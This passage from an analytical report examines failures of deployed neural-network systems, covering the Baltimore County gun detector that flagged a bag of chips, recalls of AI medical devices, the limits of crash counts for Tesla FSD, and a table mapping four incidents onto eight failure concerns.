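The principal had not seen the text message cancelling the alert. The Baltimore Banner reported that, according to Maryland's inspector general for education, anyone who opened the picture on a phone and zoomed in could overlook that message. Fifteen people received the alert, most of them only for information. The inspector general could not confirm that staff had attended training because nobody supplied attendance records.

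Griffin (2025) reported in *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* that the vendor's human reviewers had wrongly verified the image as a gun before the school's staff rejected it.

The company blamed the original error on the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified object. Nobody appears to have published the obvious test of changing the lighting and the hand separately and rerunning the network.

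The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software analyzes objects and not a person's race. This reasoning is weak because a network with no label for race can still make more mistakes about groups that rarely appear in its training data. The school district would have to compare false alerts across groups to find out whether this happens.

Fewer than 1% of the alerts since 2023 required a call to the police, but the network may still classify most frames correctly. If 7,000 cameras each supply one frame a second and the system raises 2,500 alerts a year, it raises an alert for about one frame in 88 million. Even at that rate, nearly all the alerts can be false because guns are so rare in schools. The reviewers therefore have to reject almost every alert without missing a real gun, and the system depends on their decision reaching everyone in time.

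A few weeks later, police searched nearby Parkville High School after another Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. The report does not say what set off the alert.

### Recalls of medical devices

Recall records cover a whole class of products, unlike individual cases, which become known because someone died or a reporter took an interest. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised. Sixty of them had been recalled, 182 times in total. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

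The high share of early recalls suggests that testing before release missed problems that soon appeared in use. But a "measurement error" may come from a network or from ordinary software that attaches the right result to the wrong patient, and some of the devices do not analyse images. The 6% of devices with a recall is also not a failure rate, because a device without one may be rarely used or wrong in ways that no doctor has noticed.

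### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of occasions on which the system could have failed. For the Tesla crashes, one suitable denominator is the distance that FSD has driven in poor visibility. Nine crashes would mean one every 10 million miles if that distance were 90 million miles, but one every 100 million if it were 900 million. To judge whether FSD is more dangerous than an ordinary driver, NHTSA would also need the crash rate of people driving in the same conditions.

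NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode from July 2024 onward. These figures will help, but the request does not require a breakdown by visibility or cover November 2023, when the fatal crash occurred. The number of crashes is also uncertain, because NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related and believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

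A crash count also leaves out cases where an attentive driver took over in time. In Maryland, the district knows how many alerts it received but not how many guns the cameras missed, because nobody records a gun that goes unnoticed.

The larger Thai trial avoids these problems because it recorded every eligible patient and compared the network's outputs with specialists' assessments. However, its results come from only nine sites in one national programme between December 2018 and March 2020, with the cameras, staff and software of that time. A clinic with a different camera would need its own test, and the original nine might need retesting after a software update.

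### The cases against the eight concerns

None of the investigators used Bakhshi Germi's categories, so the entries below are inferences from their reports. A dash means the published accounts give no clear evidence either way.

| Concern | Thai clinics | Tempe | Tesla | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incomplete dataset | – | Possible: no stable label for a person pushing a bicycle | – | Possible: a harmless object mistaken for a gun |
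| 2. Inadequate dataset | Likely: photographs poorer than the network required | – | Under investigation | – |
| 3. Insufficient or noisy dataset | – | – | Under investigation | – |
| 4. Ill-matched architecture | – | – | – | – |
| 5. Imperfect metrics or benchmarks | Likely: accuracy did not capture the cost of rejections | – | Under investigation | – |
| 6. Black-box behaviour | – | Possible: no explanation for the changing labels | – | Likely: two conflicting explanations |
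| 7. Defective hardware | Slow connections, but no reported defect | No sensor failures reported | – | – |
| 8. Harsh environment | Yes: poor light | Possible: night, but with street lighting | Yes: glare, fog and dust | Disputed: the company blamed lighting |
| *Not on the list:* people and the surrounding system | Yes | Yes | Under investigation | Yes |

The harsh environment is the only concern that comes up in all four cases, though much more strongly in some than in others. This may be partly because it is easy to observe. Witnesses can report fog or glare and video can confirm it, but nobody at the scene can see labelling errors made years earlier.

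The last row matters more for the list as a whole. In Tempe and Maryland, people or other software could have prevented the harm after the classifier erred. In Thailand, the problems came largely from the clinics' rooms and internet connections.

Label noise, architecture and hardware faults hardly appear in these studies and investigations, but this is weak evidence that they rarely cause harm. An investigator would need the training set to trace a failure to a wrong label or to the architecture, and companies usually keep that data private. A transient hardware fault may leave no trace in the system's log, as the radiation tests showed.

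Even basic crash data can arrive late or incomplete. Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 2023 almost seven months later. NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of possible delays in the company's other crash reports. Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection fault that it says it has fixed. Hill and Parkinson point out that redactions in the federal records further limit what the public can learn.

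Without the second-by-second record of the system's labels, the Tempe crash would have looked like a case of operator inattention, and Uber might have kept the rule that erased an object's history. The port could record similar data by saving the frames, scores, software version, hardware checks and brake commands from the minute before every emergency stop or collision. It should also save a random sample of ordinary frames and have people label them. This would reveal misses that caused no accident and let the port estimate how often misses occur, which can't be done from the public reports.
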